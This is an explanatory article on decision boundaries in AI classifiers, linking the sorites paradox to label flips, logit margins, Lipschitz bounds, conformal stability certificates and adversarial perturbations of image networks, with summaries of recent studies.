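# Borderline cases and unstable decision boundaries in AI classifiers

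## What decision boundaries and borderline cases are

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that name the object in a photograph. A language model also acts as a classifier when someone asks it for a verdict, such as whether a comment breaks a forum's rules. Inputs often vary by degrees. For example, one comment may be slightly more insulting than another, or one photograph slightly darker. But the labels are discrete, so somewhere two inputs that hardly differ must get different labels. Machine-learning researchers call the places where this happens decision boundaries. Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem, vagueness, since antiquity. Both fields use the word "borderline", but they mean different things by it.

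### Scores, labels and the boundary

An ordered sequence is a series of inputs in which each differs from the last by one small step along a known scale. For example, 101 images might morph from an ordinary photograph of a cat (image 0) to an ordinary photograph of a dog (image 100), with each image one percent further along than the one before.

*Vagueness* (Égré, 2026), an encyclopedia entry on how people and machines apply inexact categories, describes how a neural network usually labels an image. The network's intermediate layers extract features from the image, and its final layer computes a score, or logit, for each label. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest score.

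Suppose that for image 30 the network computes a score of 6.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog". The label is "cat", and the logit margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest, is 3.5. The margin then shrinks, and by image 57 the scores are 4.1 for "cat" and 4.0 for "dog". At image 58 they are 4.0 for "cat" and 4.1 for "dog". Each score has moved by only 0.1, but the label has changed from "cat" to "dog" because it depends only on which score is higher. A change of label between two versions of an input is called a flip.

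The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two labels tie. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) defines the boundary between two labels as the set of inputs where their scores are equal. With more than two labels, a tie between "cat" and "dog" matters only where no third label scores higher. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The boundary is a surface running through that space, and the morph is a row of points that crosses it between image 57 and image 58.

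An image's boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines it using the smallest perturbation δ for which x + δ gets a different label from the input x. A perturbation is a small change to an input, whether random, natural or chosen to mislead. The paper measures its size by the largest change to any single pixel value, and other measures would give other distances. The definition allows changes in every direction. Image 30 is 28 steps from the flip along the morph, but a much smaller change to its pixels, one that adds nothing doglike, may also reach the boundary.

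The logit margin and the boundary distance are different quantities, though they are easily confused. A single run of the classifier gives the margin. Computing the exact boundary distance of a deep network is intractable, so researchers search for the nearest input with a different label and use its distance as an upper estimate. The relation between the two quantities depends on how steeply the scores change around each input, so an input with a large margin can be closer to the boundary than one with a small margin. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if both quantities rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that only in such a model can a cut-off on the margin perfectly separate the inputs within any chosen distance of the boundary from the rest. They tested image classifiers trained to resist misleading perturbations, and most came close to margin consistency,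 with rank correlations between margin and estimated distance of up to 0.86. Two models showed a much weaker correlation. The margin is therefore often a fair substitute for the distance in models of this kind, but this has to be checked for each model.

### Heaps and grains

A word is vague when the range of things it applies to has no clear edge. "Tall", "bald", "old" and "heap" are all vague. The best-known puzzle about vagueness, the sorites paradox, takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides of Miletus, in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) presents the argument using grains of wheat. One grain does not make a heap. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains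 do not make a heap. The argument also works in reverse, starting from a million grains that make a heap and concluding that one grain does too.

A sorites argument needs a series of cases, each only slightly different from the next, and a word that is true of one end and false of the other. It also needs the premise, which philosophers call tolerance, that such a small difference never changes whether the word applies. Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, repeat a version with a line of men. The man in front is 1.2 metres tall, and each man behind is a millimetre taller than the one in front of him. If an extra millimetre never makes a short man not short, then the man a thousand places back, who is 2.2 metres tall, is short.

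Philosophers disagree about which premise to give up. Epistemicists hold that some exact number of grains divides heaps from non-heaps, but that nobody can find out which. Many others think the meaning of "heap" leaves the middle cases unsettled. Classifiers pose an easier problem, because anyone can run one on all 101 images and see where its labels change.

### Why a flip is unavoidable

If inputs 0 and n in a finite sequence numbered from 0 to n get different labels, then some two neighbouring inputs must also get different labels. To prove this, let k be the lowest number whose input has a different label from input 0. Such a k exists because input n has a different label, and it cannot be 0, so there is an input k − 1. Because k is the lowest, input k − 1 has the same label as input 0, and so its label differs from that of input k.

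The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or how well it was trained. A morph with smaller steps, say ten thousand images, also has a neighbouring pair with different labels, and the two images in that pair are harder to tell apart. If there are only two labels and the ends of the sequence differ, the number of flips is always odd, because every flip swaps one label for the other. To find a flip, one can test image 50, keep the half of the sequence whose ends still have different labels, and repeat. Seven tests are enough to locate one flip among the 101 images, but if there are several, the search finds only one of them.

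The same conclusion holds far beyond numbered lists. *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites* (Dzhafarov, 2016) restates a theorem that Damir and Ehtibar Dzhafarov first published in 2010. The theorem applies to any set of inputs in which each input x has one or more vicinities, which are sets that contain x and whose members count as close to it. A cover is a choice of one vicinity for every input. Two inputs a and b are connected if, for every cover, there is a finite chain of inputs from a to b in which the chosen vicinities of successive inputs overlap. The theorem is that if a and b are connected and get different labels, then there is an input x such that every vicinity of x contains two inputs with different labels.

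To see why, suppose instead that every input had at least one vicinity with a single label. These vicinities can serve as the cover, and since a and b are connected, a chain of overlapping vicinities runs from a to b. Overlapping vicinities share a member, so they must have the same label. Every vicinity in the chain would then have the same label, and so would a and b, contrary to the assumption that their labels differ.

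If the vicinity of each image in the morph consists of the image and its immediate neighbours, the theorem gives the finite result. Suppose instead that a slider moves smoothly from cat to dog, and the vicinities of each position are all the intervals around it. Then there must be a position where every interval, however short, contains images with both labels. The theorem needs only some notion of which inputs are close, not a measure of distance, so it can also be used for text, where one can say that two letters differ by a word without saying how far apart they are.

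Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, consider anything that gives responses to inputs, from a person looking at sand to a weighing scale. Three assumptions cannot all be true of such a system: that it responds to the same input the same way every time, that every input has a vicinity in which the response stays the same (tolerance), and that two connected inputs get different responses. An ordinary image classifier is consistent and gives different responses to connected inputs, so tolerance must be false for it.

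Some systems are not consistent. A language model that draws its answers at random may call image 55 a cat on one occasion and a dog on the next. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov deal with this by using the probabilities of the answers, which stay fixed for a given input. Their example is a big, rusty balance close to its tipping point. It seems absurd that adding a single atom could tip it, but acceptable that the atom could very slightly raise the probability of its tipping. The probability of the answer "dog" likewise has to change somewhere along the morph, but it can change in steps too small to notice. If someone then converts the probabilities into verdicts with a cutoff at one half, the verdict will again flip sharply from cat to dog.

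So no classifier that uses two labels on a connected scale can avoid flips. A classifier that labelled every image "cat" would have none, but it would be useless. Adding an "unsure" label only replaces one boundary with two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes a similar point about attempts to put a buffer zone between true and false. Classifiers can still differ in where the flips fall, how many there are and how much harm they cause.

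Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov consider a person who sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into "close to 1" and "not close to 1". The person must use both answers, and once a number counts as close, every larger number does too. These rules force a single cut-off but give no reason to prefer 3/4 to 3001/4000. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov conclude that the choice is arbitrary and that making it is not irrational. Epistemicists would object that a correct cut-off exists. On either view, there is little reason to fault a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at image 58 rather than image 57. A flip at image 4, where the images on both sides plainly show a cat, is much harder to excuse, as are three flips in a series of images that only become more doglike. How much a flip matters depends on how the label is used. It matters very little in a photo album, but a good deal in a tool that decides which scans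 a radiologist sees first.

### Two meanings of "borderline"

In philosophy and psychology, a borderline case is an input on which competent people hesitate or disagree about whether the category applies. Almost everyone calls a car a vehicle, but people disagree about elevators, and the same person may answer differently on different days, as Égré notes. In machine learning, "borderline" often describes an input with a small boundary distance for a given model. "Near-boundary input" is a better name for this, because the distance depends on the model as well as the input. Retraining the model moves the boundary but doesn't resolve people's disagreement about the input.

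Borderline cases also differ in whether more information would settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a case relative if present means of inquiry can't settle it but others could, and absolute if no inquiry could. A blurred photograph of a cat is a relative case, since a sharper photograph would settle it. Image 50 of the morph is an absolute case, because you can already see every pixel and there is nothing further to find out.

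An input can be clear or unclear to people, and near the model's boundary or far from it, and all four combinations occur:

- Clear and far: image 0, if the classifier labels it "cat" and no small change alters that.
- Clear but near: image 12, which anyone would call a cat, if a slight change to its pixels turns the label to "dog". Adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly in a direction chosen to make a classifier err, exploit such cases.
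- Unclear and near: image 57 in the classifier described above, if people also hesitate over it.
- Unclear but far: image 50 in some other classifier that labels everything up to image 85 "cat" and keeps that label for image 50 under any small change.

There is evidence that inputs near a decision boundary are sometimes also unclear to people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce handwritten digits on the decision boundaries of neural networks, for instance between 3 and 7. They showed 19,943 of these images to 246 people, who gave clearly divided answers for more than half of them. But the method steered the generator towards natural-looking digits, so these images are hardly typical of all inputs near a boundary.

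Unclear inputs that models classify with no sign of uncertainty seem to be common. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared human raters' votes with the labels of eight image classifiers on two collections. CIFAR-10H contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by about 51 raters. FER+ contains images of faces, each labeled for emotion by up to ten raters.

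| | CIFAR-10H (10,000 images) | FER+ (3,572 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree, models agree | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Raters agree, models divide | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Raters divide, models divide | 13.9% | 38.5% |
| Raters divide, models agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |

These rows only approximate the four combinations. Eight models can agree on an image that lies close to every model's boundary. A single dissenting rater also puts an image among the divided ones, so with 51 raters, one careless click has the same effect as real doubt. On a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even spread over all labels, average human disagreement was only 0.075 for CIFAR-10H, which suggests that much of the disagreement in the 50.4% is slight. The faces are stronger evidence, because average disagreement was 0.247, and it was still 0.156 among faces to which the models gave an average top probability above 0.95.

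Singh and Pakrashi attribute the mismatch to ordinary training practice. If seven raters see surprise in a face and three see fear, the face is labelled "surprise" in the training data, just like a face on which all ten agreed, so the model gets no sign that the raters disagreed. The results of Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. After they trained one of their networks on people's answers to the generated digits, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and human uncertainty rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

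### Why a flip is not an error

A flip is a difference between two of a classifier's outputs, whereas an error is a difference between one output and the correct label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that researchers had often blurred this distinction. They found three definitions of a successful attack in use, all of which involve changing an input x into a nearby input x′ and checking the label the classifier gives x′. The attack succeeds under "prediction change" if that label differs from the classifier's label for x, under "corrupted instance" if it differs from the correct label for x, and under "error region" if it differs from the correct label for x′.

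Suppose an authority has ruled that images 0 to 49 are cats and images 50 to 100 are dogs, and a classifier labels them all accordingly. Changing image 49 into image 50 changes its label from "cat" to "dog". This counts as a successful attack under "prediction change", and also under "corrupted instance", because "dog" is not the correct label of image 49. Only the error-region definition doesn't count it as a success, because the classifier has made no mistake. Diochnos and colleagues recommend that definition for this reason. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out the practical drawback that correct labels for the changed inputs are usually unavailable.

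Errors can also occur without flips. A classifier that labels every image up to 85 "cat" is wrong, by the same ruling, on images 50 to 85, yet its label never changes between them. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found this pattern in models that classify retinal scans. They applied six mild changes to each scan, such as a small rotation or a little blur, and counted how often the label stayed the same. Many of the wrong labels were stable. The count measures only consistency, so a model that repeats the same wrong label still scores high. A flip can also correct an error, as when a classifier wrongly labels image 20 "dog" and then correctly labels image 21 "cat".

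Where people disagree about an image, there may be no correct label to compare with, so a flip between images 57 and 58 would not show that the classifier made an error. Diochnos and colleagues explain that the three definitions coincide when the classifier is right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the correct label. A tester can meet the second condition by building a same-label sequence, an ordered series of inputs whose correct label never changes, such as one photograph of a cat at gradually increasing brightness. Every flip in such a sequence involves at least one error, because the inputs on either side of it have the same correct label. The morph is a category-crossing sequence, which begins in one category and ends in another, so a classifier that never flips must have mislabeled at least one end.

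## When a change in the input flips the label

A perturbation can flip a label only by changing the scores. Whether it does depends on how far and in which direction the scores move, and on the size of the original logit margin.

### How a score shift closes the margin

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 4.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "fox". The label is "cat" and the margin is 0.8. Someone then saves the photograph at a lower quality, and the scores become 3.5, 3.6 and 0.5. The score shift, the list of changes in the scores, is (−0.5, +0.4, 0). "Dog" has gained 0.9 on "cat", which is more than the margin of 0.8, so the label flips to "dog".

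The exact condition for a flip is that some rival label gains more on the top label than the gap between them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states this condition for language models that pick the highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. Kalita and Singh derive a simpler condition that uses only the length of the score shift, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example the length is √(0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.64. Their inequality is that a flip requires the margin to be at most √2 times this length. The proof has three steps:

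1. Let a be the size of the change in the top label's score and b the size of the change in the rival's. The rival gains most if its score rises by b while the top score falls by a, so it gains at most a + b. A flip requires this gain to cover the gap between the two labels, which is at least the margin. So the margin is at most a + b.
2. Because (a − b)² is never negative, 2ab is at most a² + b². It follows that (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), and so a + b is at most √2 × √(a² + b²).
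3. The length of the whole shift counts a² and b² and the squared changes for all other labels, so it is at least √(a² + b²).

In the example, √2 times the length of the shift is about 0.91. The margin of 0.8 is below this bound, as it must be when the label flips. But a margin below the bound does not guarantee a flip. A shift of (+0.5, +0.4, 0) has the same length but raises the margin to 0.9. A smaller number cannot replace √2, because a shift of (−0.4, +0.4, 0) brings "cat" and "dog" to an exact tie, and √2 times its length is exactly 0.8.

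Scores can shift even when the input stays the same. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran them on identical texts under different conditions, such as alone or in a batch with other texts. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If rounding moves each score by at most ε, the label can flip only when the margin between the top two scores is at most 2ε, since one can fall by ε while the other rises by ε. Kasa and colleagues found that purely numerical changes flipped labels only where the top two labels nearly tied. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* likewise found that the margin mattered far more than the size of the accumulated rounding error.

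Padding, the filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length, had a much larger effect. In the classifiers built on the language model GPT-2, the filler came before the text and moved every word to a later position. These models use each word's position as part of their input, so the padding in effect changed the input. Changing the amount of padding flipped the label in about one in five comparisons, including for texts the model had classified with high confidence.

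### A cap on how fast scores can change

Using the inequality directly means running the classifier on the perturbed input, which already gives the new label. A guarantee about untested perturbations needs a limit on how fast the scores can change, called a Lipschitz constant. A classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the scores by more than L × d.

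If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size d can flip its label only if the margin is at most √2 × L × d. Any perturbation smaller than the margin divided by (√2 × L) therefore leaves the label unchanged. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relation to compute guaranteed distances for neural networks. If L is 1, for example, a margin of 0.8 guarantees that the label will survive any perturbation smaller than about 0.57, though the true distance to the boundary may be larger.

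A useful value of L is hard to find. Computing the smallest valid one for a neural network is intractable, so the usual shortcut is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them. The product is a valid cap, but it assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can. In a real network, the change that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared the product with an estimate of how steeply the outputs change near actual inputs. For ResNet-110, a standard image network, the local estimate was 235 and the product was 23.4 billion. With the product as L, a margin of 0.8 guarantees stability only up to a distance of about 0.00000000002. The smallest possible edit to an ordinary digital image, changing one pixel value by one step out of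 255, is about 0.004 on the same scale, so the guarantee doesn't cover any edit. The local estimate is far more realistic, but it comes from a search that may have missed a steeper spot, so it can't support a guarantee.

The situation is worse for many language models. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that standard attention layers, which most of these models use to combine information from different words, have no finite Lipschitz constant. The layer multiplies parts of its input by one another, so its output can change ever faster as the input grows.

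Brau and colleagues also give an example of how little a margin means unless the constant L is known. A ResNet-56 classified one small photograph with a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so by the inequality L must be at least 100 for this network. A second network, designed with an L of 1 so that no layer can stretch distances, guaranteed its label for the same photograph up to a distance of 0.24. Such networks also need training that increases their margins, since a small margin gives a small guarantee even when L is 1. One common method of computing L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too low and a guaranteed distance that is too large.

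Turning the bound into a probability does not make it more useful. Kalita and Singh consider a formula that caps the chance of a flip at 2 × L × d divided by the margin. If the margin is less than 2 × L × d, the cap is above 100% and so places no limit on the chance of a flip. If the margin is larger, the ordinary bound already rules out a flip.

### A certificate from measured shifts

Kalita and Singh propose another way to get a guarantee from the margin alone. They measure how far the scores move on a set of calibration images and use the result to set a cut-off for new ones. The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that turn past measurements into guarantees about the next case. Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the acceptable failure rate is 5%. The procedure is:

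1. Choose the perturbations to guard against. Kalita and Singh used six: a rotation of two degrees, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint random noise, a light blur, and JPEG compression.
2. Run the classifier on each calibration image and its six altered versions. Find the version whose scores moved furthest, and multiply the length of that shift by √2. Call the result R.
3. Sort the 99 values of R from smallest to largest and take the 95th as the cut-off. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.95, rounded up if necessary.
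4. Run the classifier once on a new image. Certify the label if its margin is above the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 2.1, a photograph with a margin of 3.5 gets a certificate and one with a margin of 0.8 does not. Nobody has to alter the new photograph or know its correct label. The calibration images don't need labels either, because R depends only on the scores.

The guarantee follows from the flip inequality. Suppose a new image gets a certificate but one of the six changes still flips its label. Its margin is above the cut-off, and because the label flipped, its R is at least as large as its margin. Its R is therefore above the cut-off too, so it is larger than at least 95 of the 99 calibration values. If the new image's R is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 values, it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five.

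This argument assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 images is as likely as any other. A random sample from the same source meets this condition. If a hospital calibrates on scans from one machine and then buys another, its scans may have larger score shifts, and the guarantee no longer holds. The certificate also covers only the chosen perturbations at the chosen strengths, so it does not protect against an attacker who uses a different perturbation or strength.

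The 5% limit applies to the share of all images that are both certified and flip, not to the share of certified images that flip. In tests on 84 runs of image classifiers, with 1,000 calibration images each, the method certified 23.2% of images on average at this level, so the guarantee alone would have allowed about a fifth of those certified images to flip. Only 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped, and no run exceeded its limit.

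The certificate uses the worst of six shifts and treats each as if it pointed straight at the nearest rival label. This makes it cautious, which limits how many images it covers. At the 5% level, the method certified 63.5% of images for one group of models on fairly sharp photographs, but only 1.2% for another group on very small ones. When Kalita and Singh corrupted the small photographs more heavily, it certified less than 1% of them, though none of the certified images changed label.

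### Whether stability shows that a prediction is right

In the same tests, 98.9% of the certified labels were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The certificate guarantees only that a label is stable under small changes to the input, and a stable label can still be wrong, as many were for the retinal scans. The certified images also had large margins, which alone may explain their accuracy. For judging correctness, testing a label under perturbations is useful only if it adds information that the original scores don't already give.

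Kalita and Singh tested this with a consistency score for each image. Half of the score is the share of the six perturbations that leave the label unchanged, and the other half is higher when the top probability changes less. They compared this score with confidence, the top probability for the unaltered image.

They compared the two using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two correct predictions have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct one is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

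Across 201 evaluations on unaltered test images, consistency had a lower average AUROC than plain confidence in every group of models:

| Models | Evaluations | Plain confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Transformers, last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on small photographs | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
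| Thirteen networks of mixed design | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 |

Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The flip inequality may explain why it added so little. Whether a perturbation flips a label depends on the margin and the score shift, and the margin can already be calculated from the original scores. Consistency can add information only if the scores for wrong predictions shift differently from those for correct predictions that started with the same scores. Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the shift separated correct from wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance.

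The results were different when random noise corrupted the photographs. The networks became overconfident, and consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring the noisy photographs was the most useful test, probably because it removes some of the noise and so tends to change labels that depend on it. But consistency did worse than the margin on photographs that were already blurred. Combining consistency with confidence clearly improved an error detector on noisy images when its training included labelled examples of similar noise, but made almost no difference when it had trained only on other kinds of corruption. The benefit is therefore hard to use without knowing what kind of corruption to expect.

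Consistency also helped detect some deliberate attacks. Kalita and Singh altered images with a standard attack that adjusts the pixels step by step to make the classifier err, changing no pixel value by more than 2 out of 255. The AUROC, which here measures how well a score separates the original images from the attacked ones, was 0.83 for consistency and 0.37 for plain confidence. Confidence's value below 0.5 means that the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the originals.

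An attacker who knows about the consistency check can adapt to it. With a limit of 4 steps, the ordinary attack changed 98% of labels. When the attack put heavy weight on making the new label stable, the attacked images looked more consistent than the originals, but only 6% of attacks changed the label. With a lighter weight, 70% of attacks changed the label, and the check's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67. The check makes attacks harder, but it is a weak defence on its own.

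Studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, give more support to consistency as a sign of correctness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images by a few pixels and reworded questions, and found that stable answers were far more likely to be correct. This is compatible with the results for image classifiers, because stability can be a good sign of correctness and still add little information beyond the model's confidence score.

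In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew each chart in eight styles from the same data, so that the correct answer stayed the same, and measured how often a model gave its most common answer. They compared this agreement with the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Agreement predicted correctness better for two of the three models (AUROCs of 0.864 against 0.771 and 0.907 against 0.875), and the two measures were statistically tied for the third. Kalita and Singh's results may differ because redrawing a chart with different software is a bigger change than rotating a photograph by two degrees, or because token probabilities are a poorer measure of confidence than a classifier's top probability, but it isn't clear which.

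Agreement can mislead when a model keeps making the same mistake. Khanbayov and Kurban show that if a model's wrong answers are split evenly between two alternatives, neither can make up more than half of all its answers. Any answer the model is more than 50% likely to give must then be correct. A classifier with two labels has only one wrong label for each input, so its errors cannot be split this way, and even complete agreement doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

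They also trained one model on its own majority answers. On chart types not in the training set, its agreement rose in all five runs, while the accuracy of its majority answers fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. When a model has been trained to agree with itself, the resulting agreement is therefore poor evidence of correctness.

### Equal distances, unequal chances of a flip

Counting label flips under a few mild changes doesn't measure an input's distance from the decision boundary. That distance depends only on the nearest point where the label changes, while the chance of a random flip depends on all the points the perturbation could reach. Scher and Trügler (2022) illustrate the difference in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, using a simple rule whose boundary has a corner.

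Imagine a sheet of graph paper on which each point is an input with two features. The classifier labels a point "yes" if both its coordinates are above zero, and "no" otherwise. The "yes" region is the upper right quarter of the sheet, and its boundary consists of two straight edges that meet in a right angle at the centre. Now take three points, each exactly 1 unit from the boundary, and add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates:

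- The point (1, 10) is close to the vertical edge but far from the horizontal one. Only a large enough move to the left is at all likely to flip it, and this happens about 16% of the time.
- The point (1, 1) is close to both edges, so a move to the left or a move down can flip it. The chance is about 29%.
- The point (−0.71, −0.71) is outside the corner, with the label "no". It flips only if both coordinates rise above zero together, which happens about 6% of the time.

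The direction of the noise also matters. The point (1, 10) is still at distance 1 from the boundary, but if the noise has a horizontal standard deviation of only 0.5, the chance of a flip falls to about 2%, however much the point moves vertically within the "yes" region.

For a real classifier, Scher and Trügler describe the likely perturbations of an input as a probability distribution, draw many perturbed copies from it, and count how many get a different label. They did this with 10,000 copies of each test input in two standard data sets, including one of iris flower measurements. Ranking the inputs by their chance of keeping the label gave a partly different order from ranking them by their estimated distance from the decision boundary.

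They also tested a classifier that predicts poor visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, from ten weather variables. The data included ten alternative estimates for each hour, which show how uncertain the measurements were and which errors tend to occur together. Many of the predictions had almost no chance of flipping within this uncertainty, and none had a chance above one half. The distance to the decision boundary alone could not have shown this, because it doesn't account for the size or direction of the measurement errors.

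A random sample of perturbed copies is enough to estimate the overall chance that an input's label flips. With 10,000 independent copies, the standard error of the estimate is at most half a percentage point, regardless of the number of features, though very rare flips would need more copies. Scher and Trügler expect their method to fail for inputs with many features, such as images, because exploring the whole region around an input would take too many samples, but estimating the overall chance of a flip doesn't require exploring the whole region. Describing the perturbations that will occur in practice is harder than making this estimate, and they rely on experts in each application to do it.

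## Random noise, deliberate attacks and the distance to the boundary

Random noise rarely changes the label a network gives a clear photograph, but an attacker who chooses the perturbation can often change that label without visibly changing the photograph. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can add up if they all shift the network's scores in the same direction.

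### How tiny changes add up

A simple classifier might label greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels as "cat" or "dog". Each image consists of 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The total is the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", so the label is "cat" if the total is above zero. A classifier whose scores are weighted sums of its inputs is called linear.

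Suppose the total for a photograph of a cat is 0.8. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and lightening those with negative weights. That is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, so nobody would notice. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the label changes to "dog".

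If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes lighter or darker, the changes mostly cancel. In a typical case, about 5,050 push the total one way and 4,950 push it the other. The remaining 100 move the total by only 0.01, so the label is still "cat".

A change of 0.008 per pixel, slightly less than the attacker's 0.01, is enough to bring the total to zero. The length of this change, calculated in the same way as for a score shift, is 0.8, and no shorter change reaches the boundary. With random signs, the change would typically have to be about 0.8 per pixel, which is most of the way from black to white. Its length would then be about 80, or 100 times as long, and 100 is the square root of the number of inputs.

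In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if a linear classifier is given an image consisting of d numbers, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is usually around √d times the shortest distance to it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. The exact multiple varies because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. The paper also proves that the result holds for other classifiers, as long as the boundaries between pairs of labels are nearly flat.

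The result also applies to an attacker who can use only m random directions but may combine them freely. The smallest change that crosses the boundary is then about √(d/m) times the boundary distance. With 1% of the directions, it is 10 times the boundary distance, which may still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues tested this case on four image networks, and the measured distances were on average 4% to 10% above the prediction. In one demonstration, they allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written at various sizes and positions. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

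The graph-paper example in the previous section fits this result. The label of the point (1, 10) flipped about 16% of the time when the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation equal to the boundary distance. With 10,000 coordinates and a flat boundary, the chance would still be about 16%, but the total noise would be about 100 times as long as the boundary distance. An image can therefore keep its label under heavy random noise and still lie very close to the boundary.

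### Estimating the distance

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is easy to calculate. It is the gap between the top score and a rival label's score, divided by the rate at which that gap closes in its steepest direction. In the example above, the gap is 0.8 and closes at a rate of 1, so the distance is 0.8. With more than two labels, the distance is the smallest of these values across all rivals. The nearest rival isn't always the label with the second-highest score, because the gap to a lower-scoring label may close faster.

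In a deep network, the rate at which the gap closes varies from place to place. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) handles this by treating the network as linear at each step. If the gap is 4.0 and closes at a rate of 2.0, the boundary of a linear network would be 2.0 away, so the program moves the image by 2.0 in the steepest direction. If the gap there is 0.5 instead of zero and closes at a rate of 1.0, the program moves the image by another 0.5. It continues until the label changes. Because the steps can end exactly on the boundary, the program also lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses it.

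This procedure doesn't always find the smallest change, so its distances are upper estimates, but they were still tiny. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average change that flipped the label of GoogLeNet, one of the leading networks of the time, was 0.19% as long as the image. An earlier single-step method needed changes about 25 times as long, so a tester who relied on it would have thought the network far more stable than it was.

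### Where the boundary is close

Later studies measured in which directions the boundary is close and how it bends.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, examined the boundary near 1,000 images for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. It was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few, which were largely the same for different images. The researchers picked out 200 of these shared directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The part of an adversarial perturbation along these directions was 60% to 64% as long as the whole perturbation, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two photographs.

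The last figure helps to explain why image 30 of the morph can be far from the flip but close to the boundary in another direction. Gradually turning one photograph into another moves the image little in the directions to which these networks are most sensitive. On ImageNet, a blend of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time. When a straight blend lost the label, the researchers could always find a bent path between the two images that kept it throughout. They could do this even when one of the images was random noise that they had altered so that the network gave it the same label.

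Images share many of the directions in which the boundary curves, so a single perturbation can change the classification of many images at once. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved that such small perturbations must exist if the boundary bends around most images in certain common directions. A step in one of these directions crosses the boundary sooner than it would if the boundary were flat. The boundary is flat in most directions, which protects against random noise, but an attacker can exploit the few curved ones.

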